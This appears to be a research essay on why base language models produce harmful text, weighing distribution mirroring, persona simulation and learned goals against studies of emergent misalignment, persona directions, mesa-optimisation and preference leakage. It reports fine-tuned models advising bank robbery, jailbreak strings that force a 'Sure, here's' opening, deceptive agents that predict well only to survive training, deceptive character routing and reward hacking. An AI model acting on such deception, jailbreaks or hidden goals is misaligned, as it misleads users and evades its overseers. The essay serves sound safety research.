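If a model represents characters, training it on one trait should also change the traits that usually accompany it. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model trained to write insecure code became harmful on subjects unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes the same effect after training GPT-4o to give incorrect advice on car maintenance. Asked for quick ways to make money, the original model suggested freelance work, while the retrained one suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct answers had no such effect, and training on 120 examples of secure code returned a model trained on insecure code to 0% misaligned answers. The effect also appeared in models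 that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, but those were still assistants. If base models simulate characters, training one on insecure code should make malicious writers in general more probable, including in stories and forum posts. If the effect occurred only in models that already had an Assistant character, it would be evidence about post-training and little evidence about base models.

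An experiment described by Marks et al. counts against the idea that bad training data simply teaches a model to give bad answers, whichever character is speaking. Researchers kept the same insecure code but changed the user's request to ask for it explicitly, so that writing it no longer implied malice. The model did not become broadly misaligned. Someone who favours mirroring can reply that the model had learned to write insecure code only on request. That explains why the altered training didn't affect the model's other answers, but not why the original training affected its answers about things unrelated to code, such as robbing banks.

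In another experiment the essay describes, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. If the model had only matched the words that followed Pangolin's name in those documents, it would have produced more English sentences about Pangolin. It had apparently inferred how the character would speak from a description of it.

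### The Assistant Axis in base models

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for characters in the activations of three post-trained models. Activations are the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes a token. They had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, with five differently worded instructions per role. They then averaged the activations over each role's answers and found the directions along which these averages differed most.

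In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The default Assistant was close to the consultants' end. Lu's team defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation for the default Assistant minus the average across the roles. This axis pointed in much the same direction as the main one.

They then examined base models. First, they gave the base version of Gemma 2 27B the answers that the post-trained version had written, and the main directions were nearly identical in the two versions. A base model evidently distinguishes the same kinds of speaker in text it reads. They then used steering, which adds a direction to the activations while the model generates text, to test whether a base model also uses this distinction when it writes.

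Researchers steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B along the Assistant axis, a direction that marks the Assistant after post-training. The models completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as" 400 times at each steering strength. When the models were steered towards the Assistant, more completions described therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, and fewer mentioned a religious purpose. The speakers also more often called themselves friendly, kind or helpful. Neither opening mentions AI, so the axis seems to mark helpful people even before post-training.

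This is the most direct evidence that base models hold something like characters, but it has two limits. Lu and colleagues extracted the axis from post-trained models, so the steering test shows that the direction is meaningful in the base models, but not that it is the main way they distinguish speakers when they write. Both base models also date from 2024, so their pretraining data may have included a good deal of chatbot text.

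The axis doesn't measure malice either. In the post-trained models, an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers to later questions. Across all the roles, distance from the Assistant correlated only moderately with harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52). In terms of the mixture, moving away from the Assistant makes other characters more probable, and the amount of harm depends on which characters they are.

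### A feature for villains

OpenAI's researchers used a sparse autoencoder to study what had changed inside GPT-4o when it became misaligned. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's activations as combinations of a few "features" from a large dictionary. The researchers trained it on the base model underlying GPT-4o because they hypothesised that the features that matter for generalisation had formed in pretraining.

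One feature became notably more active after training on incorrect data than on correct data. To find out what it represented, the researchers searched internet text for the passages that activated it most. These included a transcript of German airmen in the Second World War laughing about firing on crowds, a villain in fan fiction plotting a forced marriage, and a man boasting of a foolproof system for seducing women. The researchers named the feature the "misaligned persona" feature.

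This feature helps cause the misaligned behaviour. Adding it to the activations of the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, although some were incoherent. Subtracting it from the retrained models made them less misaligned, removing the problem almost completely in the model trained on insecure code and less fully in the one trained on bad legal advice.

The evidence is weaker for base models. The dictionary came from the base model, so the feature exists there, but OpenAI ran its steering experiments on post-trained models. The published passages also don't show whether the feature tracks bad characters or bad speech, because every quotation is itself cruel or manipulative. A cleaner test would give the same harmless line, such as a request for the salt, to a murderer in one story and a nurse in another. If the feature activated only on the murderer's request, it would be tracking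 the character.

### Whether any result could count against it

With no limit on the characters, the mixture formula can reproduce any behaviour. For each possible continuation, one can invent a character who always writes it and give that character the same probability that the model gives the continuation. The sum then matches the model's output probabilities exactly. Even a model that produced harmful text only on certain dates could be described as simulating a character who does the same.

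Emergent misalignment, in which models trained on insecure code also became harmful on other subjects, is not evidence for persona simulation if the claim would have fit the opposite result equally well. Had the models stayed harmless on other subjects, a defender of the claim could have said that most insecure code comes from well-meaning programmers in a hurry, so the training implied a careless character rather than a malicious one.

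One reply is that the account predicts a change relative to the model before training. Suppose 1% of programmers are malicious and plant a vulnerability in half their programs, while the other 99% leave one by accident in 5% of theirs. A single vulnerable program then raises the probability that the programmer is malicious from 1% to about 9%. Carelessness is still the more likely explanation, but because malice has become more probable, finding no increase in malicious behaviour would have counted against the account.

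This reply only partly works. By the same arithmetic, a second vulnerable program raises the probability of malice to 50%, and a few dozen make it nearly certain. A defender can avoid that result by adding a third character, who is always careless and never malicious. But the theory doesn't determine whether to include this character, and the objection is that theorists can make such choices after seeing the result.

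Some cases leave less room for this. Marks and his co-authors mention a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did for part of the 19th century. Old names are better evidence for a 19th-century writer than for a modern one, so it would be hard to argue for the opposite prediction. The general remedy is that, before testing the model, researchers estimate from the training data, or from people, which traits go together, so that the account can be shown to be wrong. It would also be wrong if the rate of harmful output stayed the same however clearly the text identified a different speaker, because changing p(z | x) should change the sum.

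### Errors that no person would make

Language models make mistakes that don't seem to fit any human character. Marks and his co-authors list several, including claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and miscounting the letter R in "strawberry". Some models also comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a particular string of near-gibberish, which no sensible reader would take as a reason to comply.

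Their reply separates the character from the model's ability to portray it. An author who can't count the letters in a word can't reliably write a character who can. Researchers found the strings by searching for text that would make the answer open with something like "Sure, here's". After that opening, a compliant character would give the instructions. The essay likens the attack to getting a novelist drunk so that the characters behave oddly.

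The reply is convincing for spelling and arithmetic, where the model plainly lacks the skill, but less so for harmful text. If any harmful output can come either from a character or from a fault in the portrayal, persona simulation covers more cases but predicts less about each one. For example, many of the nonsense prompts that made GPT-2 abusive contained offensive words, which might suggest an abusive speaker, but the prompts might equally have disrupted the network in a way unrelated to speakers. One test is whether the text that follows such a prompt reads as the voice of one consistent person, as it should if the prompt works by suggesting a character.

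### What counts as a persona

These researchers mean different things by "character". Andreas mainly means an author with beliefs, desires and intentions. Marks and his co-authors usually mean someone who appears in the text, but they also allow for an implicit author. In the experiments by Lu's team and OpenAI, a persona is in practice a direction in the model's activations.

The predictions depend on whether z is the author or the character. Suppose a kind person is writing a thriller and the villain is about to speak. The estimate of harm may be low if z is the author, but it should be high if z is the villain. A defender can include both in the formula by summing over authors and then over the characters each author might write. This is reasonable, but it adds more quantities that nobody can observe directly.

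Some text has no character in any of these senses. Andreas notes that training corpora include text from automated processes, which have no intentions to infer. Even a trained assistant can revert to such text. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given only a placeholder, the word "prompt" in curly brackets, it continued what looked like a Python script. Lu's team also found that the main directions separating their roles accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations when post-trained models answered ordinary chat messages. They think the rest probably reflects content and syntax. Simulating characters is therefore only part of what a language model does, even if that part matters most for harmful text.

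### Finding what one looks for

Lu's team began with a list of roles, drawn up with the help of another language model, and found directions that distinguish roles. The method probably couldn't have found anything else. Marks and his co-authors raise a related concern. Features that a model keeps from pretraining may be easier for people to interpret than those it learns later, in which case researchers would overestimate how much a post-trained model reuses from pretraining. They compare this to the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where it is easiest to look.

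OpenAI's method is less open to this criticism, because the researchers selected features by how much they changed in training and interpreted them only afterwards. Steering also helps answer it, since a direction that only looked like a character would not be expected to change who seems to be speaking. But steering along almost any direction will change the text somehow, and people or language models still have to label the change. In the base-model experiment, Lu's team chose eight to ten labels after summarising the completions, and used a language model as the judge.

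A stricter test would compare persona directions with directions for topic, genre and style from the same base model, and measure which best predict harmful continuations of new prompts. If genre directions predicted them equally well, continuing a horror story would explain the harmful text as well as simulating a murderer would. Even if persona directions predicted best, that would not rule out a disposition that belongs to no character. Lu's team subtracted the average across all the roles before looking for the main directions, which would remove any tendency that was equally strong in every role.

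## The claim that training gives the model goals of its own

The emergent disposition account is about tendencies of this kind, which belong to no particular character. Researchers who argue about it often have different claims in mind, ranging from the weakest, that the weights favour certain kinds of text, to the strongest, that the network plans.

### A bias, a preference or a goal

A standing bias is a lean towards certain text, whichever character is speaking. In the terms of the persona mixture, it multiplies the odds of a harmful line by the same factor k for every character z:

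odds_model(harm | x, z) = k · odds_data(harm | x, z)

If k is 2, a helpful character who would otherwise write a harmful line 1% of the time writes one about 2% of the time, and a malicious character goes from 50% to 67%. To show such a bias, researchers would have to know how often real writers of each kind produce harmful lines, then find that the model's characters produce them more often across many kinds, including the gentle ones. Occasional nastiness in every character would not be evidence of the bias, because real people are occasionally nasty too.

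A model that prefers a result should choose it however the prompt is worded. Suppose a set of prompts describes a control room with a red button and a green one. In half the prompts the red button switches a computer off, and in the other half the green one does. A model biased towards the word "red" would choose the same button in both halves, while a model that preferred to keep the computer running would choose whichever button left it on. The test also needs several characters, since a computer in a story has an obvious reason to stay on. If an engineer ordered to switch it off leaves it on more often than human authors would have him do, the preference probably doesn't come from the character.

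If the network has a goal, it chooses its predictions for their effects. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) describes a network that aims to maximise its accuracy over a long stretch of text. It might predict badly now to make later predictions easier, for instance by turning a conversation into a recital of the alphabet. Evidence for a goal would have to show the network giving up immediate accuracy when doing so improves later accuracy, and not otherwise. It should also cover the network's internal workings, because many things without a purpose behave as if they had one.

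### Learned optimisation

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is for from what it pursues. A bottle cap, for example, is for keeping water in a bottle, but it doesn't pursue that goal. The paper calls a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimiser in this sense because it searches for weights that lower the loss. The network it produces usually isn't an optimiser, but it could be, and the paper calls a network that is one a mesa-optimiser. A mesa-optimiser's objective is whatever happened to work during training, so it can differ from the one the developers specified.

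The case that a base model might have a goal can be set out in four premises:

1. Many inner mechanisms would predict the training text about equally well.
2. Some of these mechanisms pursue goals.
3. Training could find one of them.
4. Mechanisms that agree on the training text may behave differently on new inputs.

It follows that a base model might have a goal that its performance on the training text doesn't reveal.

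The 2023 paper supports the claim about many mechanisms by listing several candidates. A language model might be a loose collection of heuristics, a simulator that picks a human to imitate, a predictive model of the world, an agent that minimises its loss, or a deceptive agent that seeks power and predicts well only to get through training. Hubinger and colleagues discard some of these, including the heuristics and the simulator of single humans, because they doubt that these could reach human-level performance. What people write depends on their surroundings, so a good predictor has to model more than the author. This reasoning concerns very capable models, so it gives no reason to discard heuristics for a base model of 7 billion parameters.

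Why would training find a goal-directed mechanism at all? In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues pointed to the variety of situations a network has to handle. Their toy model gives training a fixed budget P of optimisation, measured in bits, each of which halves the set of possible policies. Building a network that can do x bits of its own searching costs f(x), and training divides the rest of the budget among N kinds of situation. Each situation then receives

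(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose 1,000 bits are available to divide equally among the kinds of situation a network faces. Making the network able to search uses 200 of them, and the search then adds 10 bits in each kind of situation. With 10 kinds, each gets 100 bits without the search and 90 with it. With 100 kinds, each gets 10 without it and 18 with it. Search gives a net gain once there are more than 20 kinds, because the network can apply it to each one.

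The web contains far more than 20 kinds of situation, but they overlap more than the paper's model assumes. The model treats every situation as needing a completely different policy, whereas a recipe and a court record share most of their grammar and many of their facts. The paper also describes pressures against learning a planner. Training improves a network in small steps, so it can't easily reach a planner if a half-formed one is useless. Any limit on computing time also favours ready-made heuristics, and a base model has only a fixed number of layers in which to compute each token.

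Predicting human authors may provide the missing path to goals of the model's own. People plan, so a network that predicts them well probably needs some machinery for planning, and each step in building that machinery lowers the loss. Both papers suggest that training could then reuse it to serve the network's own objective. This seems the most relevant reason to expect goals in a base model, because it starts from something pretraining clearly rewards.

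A simple example in the 2019 paper illustrates the claim about new inputs. An agent learns to reach the doors in a set of mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, it may head for the doors or for the red objects, and we can't tell which from its training record. A base model's new inputs include both unprecedented prompts and its own output, which it has to continue and which may resemble nothing in the corpus.

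So far the argument shows only that the model could have goals of its own. The same premises also allow for a network that responds to strange inputs with gibberish or unusual courtesy. To show that goals are likely, the argument's defenders need a reason to think that training favours goals over these alternatives.

### What a goal would cost

The main argument against this claim is that a goal other than prediction will sometimes favour a less accurate output, which the training loss penalises. In a footnote to the 2023 paper, Hubinger and colleagues write that a network with such a goal must either lose some accuracy or predict well only as a means of surviving training.

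The penalty grows faster than the distortion. In the earlier example, an insult follows the forum post 3% of the time. A network that assigns the insult a probability of 6% has an excess loss of 0.0097 in that context, while one that assigns it 3.3% has an excess loss of 0.00015. The second error is a tenth as large, but its penalty is about 67 times smaller, because near the minimum the excess loss grows roughly with the square of the error. Training therefore corrects a slight bias very weakly, even though it pushes strongly against a large one.

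The penalty is harder to see when such contexts are rare. If they make up one token in 10,000, the network that doubles the rate of insults adds about a millionth to its average loss, too little to notice on a training curve. Training still corrects the error a little each time such a context comes up, but a low average loss is poor evidence that a base model is unbiased in the few contexts where its output could be harmful.

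Defenders of the account can also argue that contexts that never occur in training add nothing to the loss. This reply is weaker for a standing bias that affects every character, because the bias would also affect the characters in the training documents, where it would raise the loss. To add nothing to the training loss, a disposition would have to stay inactive on anything resembling the corpus. A network might acquire such a disposition by accident, as the maze agent does with red objects, but to acquire one by design it would have to recognise when it is in training.

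Hubinger and colleagues consider how likely pretraining is to produce a deceptive agent. They think the usual argument for expecting deception is much weaker here, because it relies on the intended goal being complicated. "Satisfy human preferences" is hard to specify even for a system that understands the world perfectly, so training might produce a system that has some simpler goal and works out what its trainers want to see. "Predict the next token", however, is already about as simple as a goal can be.

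A predictor also needs a rule for how the world becomes training text, including which websites the developers collected and how they filtered them. That rule must extend to cases the data never covered, such as text from the future. An agent that seeks power needn't store such a rule, since it can work out which continuation serves it best when it generates text, but it must store a way of recognising what it seeks. It is unclear which takes less to specify, and nobody can yet measure either in a real network, so I would give this comparison little weight.

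### No reward for effects on the world

Pretraining scores each prediction against a document that already exists. When a model predicts the 501st token, it sees the document's first 500 tokens, even if it would have predicted different ones. Its predictions can't change the text that follows, so training never rewards it for trying to influence that text. Training does encourage the model to compute things early that help it predict later tokens, but it passes that information forward through its internal activations, not through the text.

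Pretraining does not reward a model for the consequences of its output, so two popular illustrations of learned goals apply less well to base models. The maze agent received a reward for where it went. Evolution, which Hubinger and colleagues offer as an analogy, selected human ancestors for their effects on the world, but it produced humans who pursue aims other than spreading their genes. In both cases, the learned goal was a distorted version of the consequences that the training process rewarded.

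A short-sighted training process could still produce a network that plans far ahead. In their 2023 paper, Hubinger and colleagues accept that base models probably have the ability to plan long-term, since they have to predict people who plan. They also expect the models to learn eventually how they fit into the world, because this helps with predicting papers about AI, the behaviour of AI companies and any of the models' own output that ends up in the data. But using the ability to plan for a goal of the network's own would be an extra step, and pretraining doesn't reward it. Hubinger and colleagues think this step becomes much more likely in reinforcement learning, which comes after the base model is finished.

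### Agency that comes from the characters

If simulated characters already account for the scheming in a model's output, training may not have to build a separate schemer. Marks and colleagues argue that, when a network is trained into an assistant, it can already produce many kinds of goal-directed behaviour by simulating people, so they expect training to adapt this ability before it builds something new. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers.

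Networks can acquire agency without simulating a character. Some that started from random weights learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning, without any human games to imitate. But those networks received a reward for winning, whereas base models are trained to predict text.

Simulated characters can explain a base model's harmful text without the model having goals of its own. That is some reason to doubt that it has such goals, but it doesn't prove that it has none. It also doesn't rule out a standing bias, because a bias requires no agency. For example, a network could portray every character's aims faithfully and still make all the characters slightly too rude.

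### Shoggoths, routers and operating systems

Marks and colleagues set out a range of views on how much agency belongs to the network itself in the case of assistants. They use "agency" to mean, roughly, having preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred states.

The view at one end of the range is called the shoggoth, after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. It holds that the network has its own, possibly incomprehensible, aims and plays the Assistant as an actor plays Hamlet. Just as an actor could make Hamlet call for higher pay for actors, the network could distort the Assistant or stop playing it. Knowing the Assistant's character would then not be enough to predict the system's behavior.

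The view at the other end of the range compares the network to an operating system that runs the simulation, and any goals belong to the simulated characters. A looser version allows post-training to add simple mechanisms, such as a filter that keeps sexual content out of everything the model writes. Such a filter would be a constant bias across all characters, but it wouldn't be a goal.

The router is an intermediate case. If a developer trains an assistant to keep users engaged, the network might learn to switch between characters until one holds the user's attention, although none of the characters has that aim. Marks and his co-authors give an example involving deception. A network can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. The developer trains it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to make Alice lie, or it could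 switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, which would mislead the user even though Bob is telling the truth. Marks and his co-authors expect a router to be crude, to work mainly in situations like those in post-training, and always to leave some character speaking.

The essay also considers stories whose plots lead to outcomes none of the characters intended, as when a helpful machine gradually becomes corrupt. In a base model, this effect can look like a bias in the network. For example, every character in a set of prompts may eventually turn cruel because the prompts read like the opening of a horror novel. A test for persistent bias therefore has to vary the genre as well as the speaker.

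The whole range describes models after post-training. A footnote describes views that attribute agency to base models as "especially extreme" and sets them aside without arguing against them, so the essay is not evidence that they are wrong.

When Claude Opus 4.6 received the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it treated the line as part of a programming notebook and continued with the file's metadata. Marks and his co-authors count such behaviour against strong shoggoth views, since a network with firm goals might be expected to show them outside conversations too. This inference is reasonable for an agent that often acts on its goals, but an agent that predicts accurately until something is at stake would have written the same metadata.

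They also report exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the subject every time it was given a heading about synthesising anthrax and the first step, again outside any conversation. Its preferences also affected its predictions of coin flips, which was not true of its base model. Post-training can evidently create tendencies that affect text outside the Assistant's own lines, so researchers can't assume that a tendency found in a finished assistant was already in the base model.

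### Whether stated preferences drive behaviour

Language models give consistent answers when researchers ask which outcomes they prefer. These answers matter little unless they are connected to the models' other behavior. Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested this connection in five leading assistants in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026).

Each model chose between every pair of 72 entities that a user might donate to, and separately ranked 36 of them. The two rankings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. The models also tended to recommend donations to the entities they preferred (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98) and refused more often to give advice about the ones they liked less (0.57 to 0.83). The donation result is weaker than it looks, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I donate to?" are nearly the same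 question. The models were also told in the prompt that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged them to use their own preferences.

A better test uses a task whose right answer has nothing to do with the preference. Slama's team gave the models yes-or-no reading questions and told them that correct answers would win money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money went to an entity they preferred, one showed the opposite tendency, and two showed no clear relationship. On longer tasks in which the models acted as agents, preferences made no detectable difference.

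*Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports a similar result for effort. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for imaginary competitions, where winning would fund something they had said they valued, such as saving 60 giant pandas. None of them wrote reliably better for outcomes they preferred. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives made no difference. Telling them to try harder did improve the writing. Calling them "world-class" rather than "skilled" also improved it on two of the tasks, as we would expect if they were simulating a writer of the stated ability.

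One commenter objected that the models could probably tell the competitions were fake. The reply was that the models wrote worse when the same kind of prompt included outcomes such as funding ethnic bioweapons, so the stakes sometimes affected their writing. But post-training had presumably taught the models to avoid helping with bioweapons, so this effect may come from a trained aversion rather than a general tendency to work towards outcomes they prefer.

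Other evidence points the opposite way. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had models score 100 leisure activities, then asked them in a new conversation to pick between two at random. GPT-5.5's scores correlated with its "random" picks at 0.82. When it could use a clock as a source of randomness, the correlation was still 0.53, partly because the model often chose how to interpret the time after reading it. When it had a coin-flip tool, the correlation fell to 0.14. Two Claude models showed no bias when they reasoned longest.

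The contrast with the coin suggests that preferences have most influence where the task leaves room for discretion. A model can use a clock reading to justify either choice, while heads normally means the first option. That would also explain why preferences affect advice so strongly and reading accuracy so little. It doesn't explain why, in an exploratory experiment by Betley and colleagues, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

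Even a preference that affects behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences from standard questionnaires with those inferred from strategic games. The models' questionnaire answers gave more weight to their partner's payoff and to the environment than their choices in the games did. A goal that guided the network's outputs in general should produce more consistent preferences than these.

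All these experiments used models that had already been trained as assistants, so they provide little direct evidence about base models. Betley and colleagues suggest that the leakage may partly come from post-training, which teaches assistants to weigh certain values against a user's instructions. The preferences may also belong to the Assistant character rather than the network. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) examines this possibility by measuring preferences under different personas. To attribute a preference to pretraining, researchers would have to find it in the choices of characters that the base model simulates and that have no reason to share it.

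### Who holds which view

Most researchers start from role-play or simulation when they write about what a model's "I" refers to. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) lists janus, Shanahan and, more recently, the philosopher David Chalmers among them.

The researchers who did most to develop the case for learned goals are cautious about applying it to base models. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues expected learned optimisation mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. By 2023 Hubinger and colleagues thought that large language models were plausibly predictive models of the world, and that the problem of learned goals was easier in training on prediction than in any other case they knew of. They were much less sure what reinforcement learning would produce.

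Marks and colleagues are uncertain where today's assistants fall on their range. They did not find that characters became a worse guide to behaviour during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but they think this could change as training grows.

Owain Evans, who directs the research group Truthful AI and co-wrote *Value Leakage*, gave his current guess in an interview with Qureshi (2026) for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He thinks most sophisticated agency in language models works through personas rather than a hidden alien agent. He sees a possible exception in reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its training scores it. This might reflect a drive to maximise reward that training hasn't fully absorbed into the Assistant's character. A base model has never received that kind of reward, although its training data may include text from models that have.

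## What each account predicts from one checkpoint to the next

Distribution mirroring, persona simulation and the emergent disposition account compete only where they predict different text. On prompts that resemble the training data, mirroring and simulation predict the same text. Suppose some character z wrote each document in a corpus. By the law of total probability, the share of cases in which continuation y follows text x is

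q(y | x) = Σ_z q(z | x) · q(y | x, z)

This is the persona mixture, with the data's frequencies in place of the model's estimates. A model that infers the characters perfectly therefore behaves the same as one that reproduces the frequencies perfectly, even if the two compute different things internally.

*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), a paper on general-purpose learning agents, states the general result that a weighted mixture of predictive models is itself a predictive model. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) applies this reasoning to language models. It shows that if a model fits its training distribution exactly, its completions average over the hidden "concepts" that could have produced the prompt, each weighted by its probability given the prompt. *PICLe* (2024) uses the same formula with personas in place of concepts. The mathematics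 is the same whether the hidden variable is a character, a topic or a genre, so neither paper's formula is evidence that a network represents characters.

### Where mirroring and simulation separate

Andreas describes training text as samples from a population of agents with different beliefs and desires, and a language model as a smoothed version of the distribution of those samples. The two accounts explain the smoothing differently. One of his examples is the opening "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Hardly anyone claims this, so the training text contains few endings to copy, and writing a plausible one requires some idea of what else someone who did claim it would believe.

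In an invented forum, hostile people post about gardening but never about sailing. When a gardening thread opens with a hostile remark, the next line is an insult half the time. In sailing threads, 1% of lines are insults. If someone then opens a sailing thread with a hostile remark, a model that generalises by topic gives an insult a probability of about 1% as the next line, and a model that generalises by speaker gives it about 50%. Both models could have the same loss on everything already in the forum.

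If mirroring counts the speaker's hostility as part of the context, it also predicts 50%, the same as simulation. Each account needs a narrower form to make its predictions distinct. Mirroring then predicts that the rate of harmful output follows the measured frequency of harm after text with similar wording, topic and genre. Simulation predicts that an estimate of the speaker carries over from one topic to another and predicts harm better than topic and genre do. The emergent disposition account predicts that, whichever speaker the model is writing as, it produces some harmful output that neither mirroring nor simulation can explain.

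According to the 2021 paper on Bayesian inference, a model's error becomes as low as possible even on a prompt whose format is unlike anything in training, if the prompt contains enough examples and each one gives more information about the hidden concept than the strange format takes away. If the concept is a character, many consistent cues about the speaker should therefore steer the output even in a bizarre prompt.

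### A disposition that resembles a character

The emergent disposition account can be just as hard to tell from simulation. According to *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), whenever someone splits a model's output distribution into two parts, the weighted average of their behaviour equals the model's own, so one part behaves at least as well as the whole and the other at least as badly. A model that writes harmful text 10% of the time could be a mixture of a speaker that never does (90%) and one that always does (10%), or an equal mixture of two speakers that do so 4% and 16% of the time. Both splits give the same 10% rate, so neither shows that the network contains such speakers.

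A simulated character should become less probable when the text is evidence against him. Suppose a network simulates a heckler with a starting probability of 10%, who writes a polite line 20% of the time, while other speakers do so 95% of the time. One polite line cuts his probability to 2.3%, and two cut it to 0.5%. If the network instead has its own pull towards insults, which takes over in 10% of its output, the rate would stay near 10% however long the politeness lasted. A defender of simulation can't explain that steady rate by calling the pull a heckler who has a 10% probability in every context, because his probability should fall with each polite line. The defender can still propose a heckler who stays polite until a certain moment, but then has to predict when he will start insulting people.

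It can be unclear which account explains a model's behavior, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's coin-flip predictions show. Marks and colleagues wrote a user message in which a coin flip would decide between a dice problem and a script for poisoning a city's water. The model predicted heads, which led to the dice problem, 88% of the time and tails 1% of the time. Its predictions still favored the more agreeable task across 50 versions that varied the tasks and swapped the sides of the coin.

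Marks and his co-authors offer three explanations. The network may have preferences of its own, it may predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would like, or the Assistant's traits may leak into everything the network writes, including the user's lines. They think the result does little to show which explanation is right. If the Assistant's traits are leaking, its other traits, such as courtesy, would probably appear too, whereas a preference of the network's own could appear without them.

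Researchers also define key terms differently. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reserves "character" for a persistent internal disposition and "persona" for its outward expression, so a model can have a bad character that rarely shows. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) defines a disposition claim as the claim that a model carries something into contexts it was never trained on. Claims about simulated characters also fit this definition, since a model that has learned to write a villain can write him into a new plot.

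### Six predictions

With the accounts in their narrower forms, they give different answers to six questions about a base model and its checkpoints.

| Question | Distribution mirroring | Persona simulation | Emergent disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does harmful output track? | How often harm follows similar text in the data mix | Cues about who is speaking | Neither |
| Do harmful traits change together? | Only if they occur together in the text | Yes, if the same kinds of people have them | A bias raises them all, while a goal raises those that serve it |
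| Do descriptions in the training data change behaviour without demonstrations? | Hardly | Yes, for the character described | No |
| Do the same prompts stay harmful at later checkpoints? | Increasingly, while the mix is fixed | Increasingly, where the speaker is clear | Yes, once the tendency has formed |
| Do two runs on the same data agree? | Yes, on familiar text | Yes, on familiar kinds of character | Not necessarily |
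| Does the tendency survive a change of data? | No, it follows the new mix | Only if the new data leaves the characters as they were | Yes, at least for a while |

Changing the mix of training data can also change which speakers appear in it. Removing comment-section quarrels from a corpus removes the people who quarrel. A fair comparison changes either the mix or the speakers and holds the other fixed. One way is to keep the number of cruel lines the same but give half of them to characters whom the story presents as kind. The mirroring account then predicts little change in the overall rate of harmful text, while the simulation account predicts that a character's kindness becomes a weaker sign that their lines will be harmless.

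The simulation account predicts that traits change together, and *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) applies this prediction to truthfulness. It assumes that the people and outlets that produced the training text fall into groups, and that truthful ones, such as the BBC and the *New York Times*, have similar beliefs and styles. Truthfulness on one subject would therefore suggest truthfulness on others.

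Similarity to the training data could explain the spread of harm without simulation. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, studied models with emergent misalignment. The closer a test prompt was to the fine-tuning data in the base model's representations, the more evil the tuned model's answers were, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. They conclude that the effect differs fundamentally from a change of persona. Harm that spreads to neighbouring subjects is therefore weak evidence for simulation. Stronger evidence would be a model that produces harmful text on a distant subject when the speaker is the same, but little on a nearby subject when the speaker is different. Simulation also doesn't predict how large the effect will be. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona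 selection model doesn't predict how coherent the new persona will be, or whether it accounts for everything the model does.

The predictions of mirroring and simulation differ most for data that describes a behavior without demonstrating it, such as the Pangolin documents, which stated that a character speaks German but included nothing it said in German. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used a similar design on a larger scale in *Alignment Pretraining*. They added synthetic documents about AI systems facing risky choices, which made up about 1% of the pretraining data, and then had base models choose an action as "an AI assistant". They wrote no documents for 1,503 of their 4,174 questions, so an effect on those questions could not come from a matching document.

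A base model's alignment prior is the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviours it draws from when prompted to act as a given persona. All three accounts allow for such a distribution but differ over what determines it. Some of the added documents are science fiction passages and film plots that show the machine making its choice, so they come close to demonstrating the behaviour. A stricter version of the experiment would use only documents that report a character's reputation, such as that the engineers trusted it, and leave out everything the character says or does.

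**The same prompts at later checkpoints.** Huang and Cai distinguish how much a model yields to users on average across test items from the item map, which records how much it yields on each item. The same distinction applies to harmful text. A model might produce harmful text after 20% of prompts at each of two checkpoints, but after entirely different prompts. If the data mix is fixed, mirroring predicts that the map will settle, because the frequencies the model is approaching don't change. A stable average with a map that kept shifting would be hard to explain on any of the three accounts, and would suggest that the harm comes from noise in the model's weights.

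Sampling noise can make the prompts that most often produce harmful text appear to change between checkpoints, even when the underlying harm rates haven't. Suppose the harm rate averages 20% across prompts, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and a tester samples ten completions per prompt. Chance then adds a variance of 0.015 to the measured rates, compared with 0.010 from real differences between prompts, so two rounds of tests on the same checkpoint would correlate at only about 0.4. With 100 completions per prompt, the correlation would be about 0.87.

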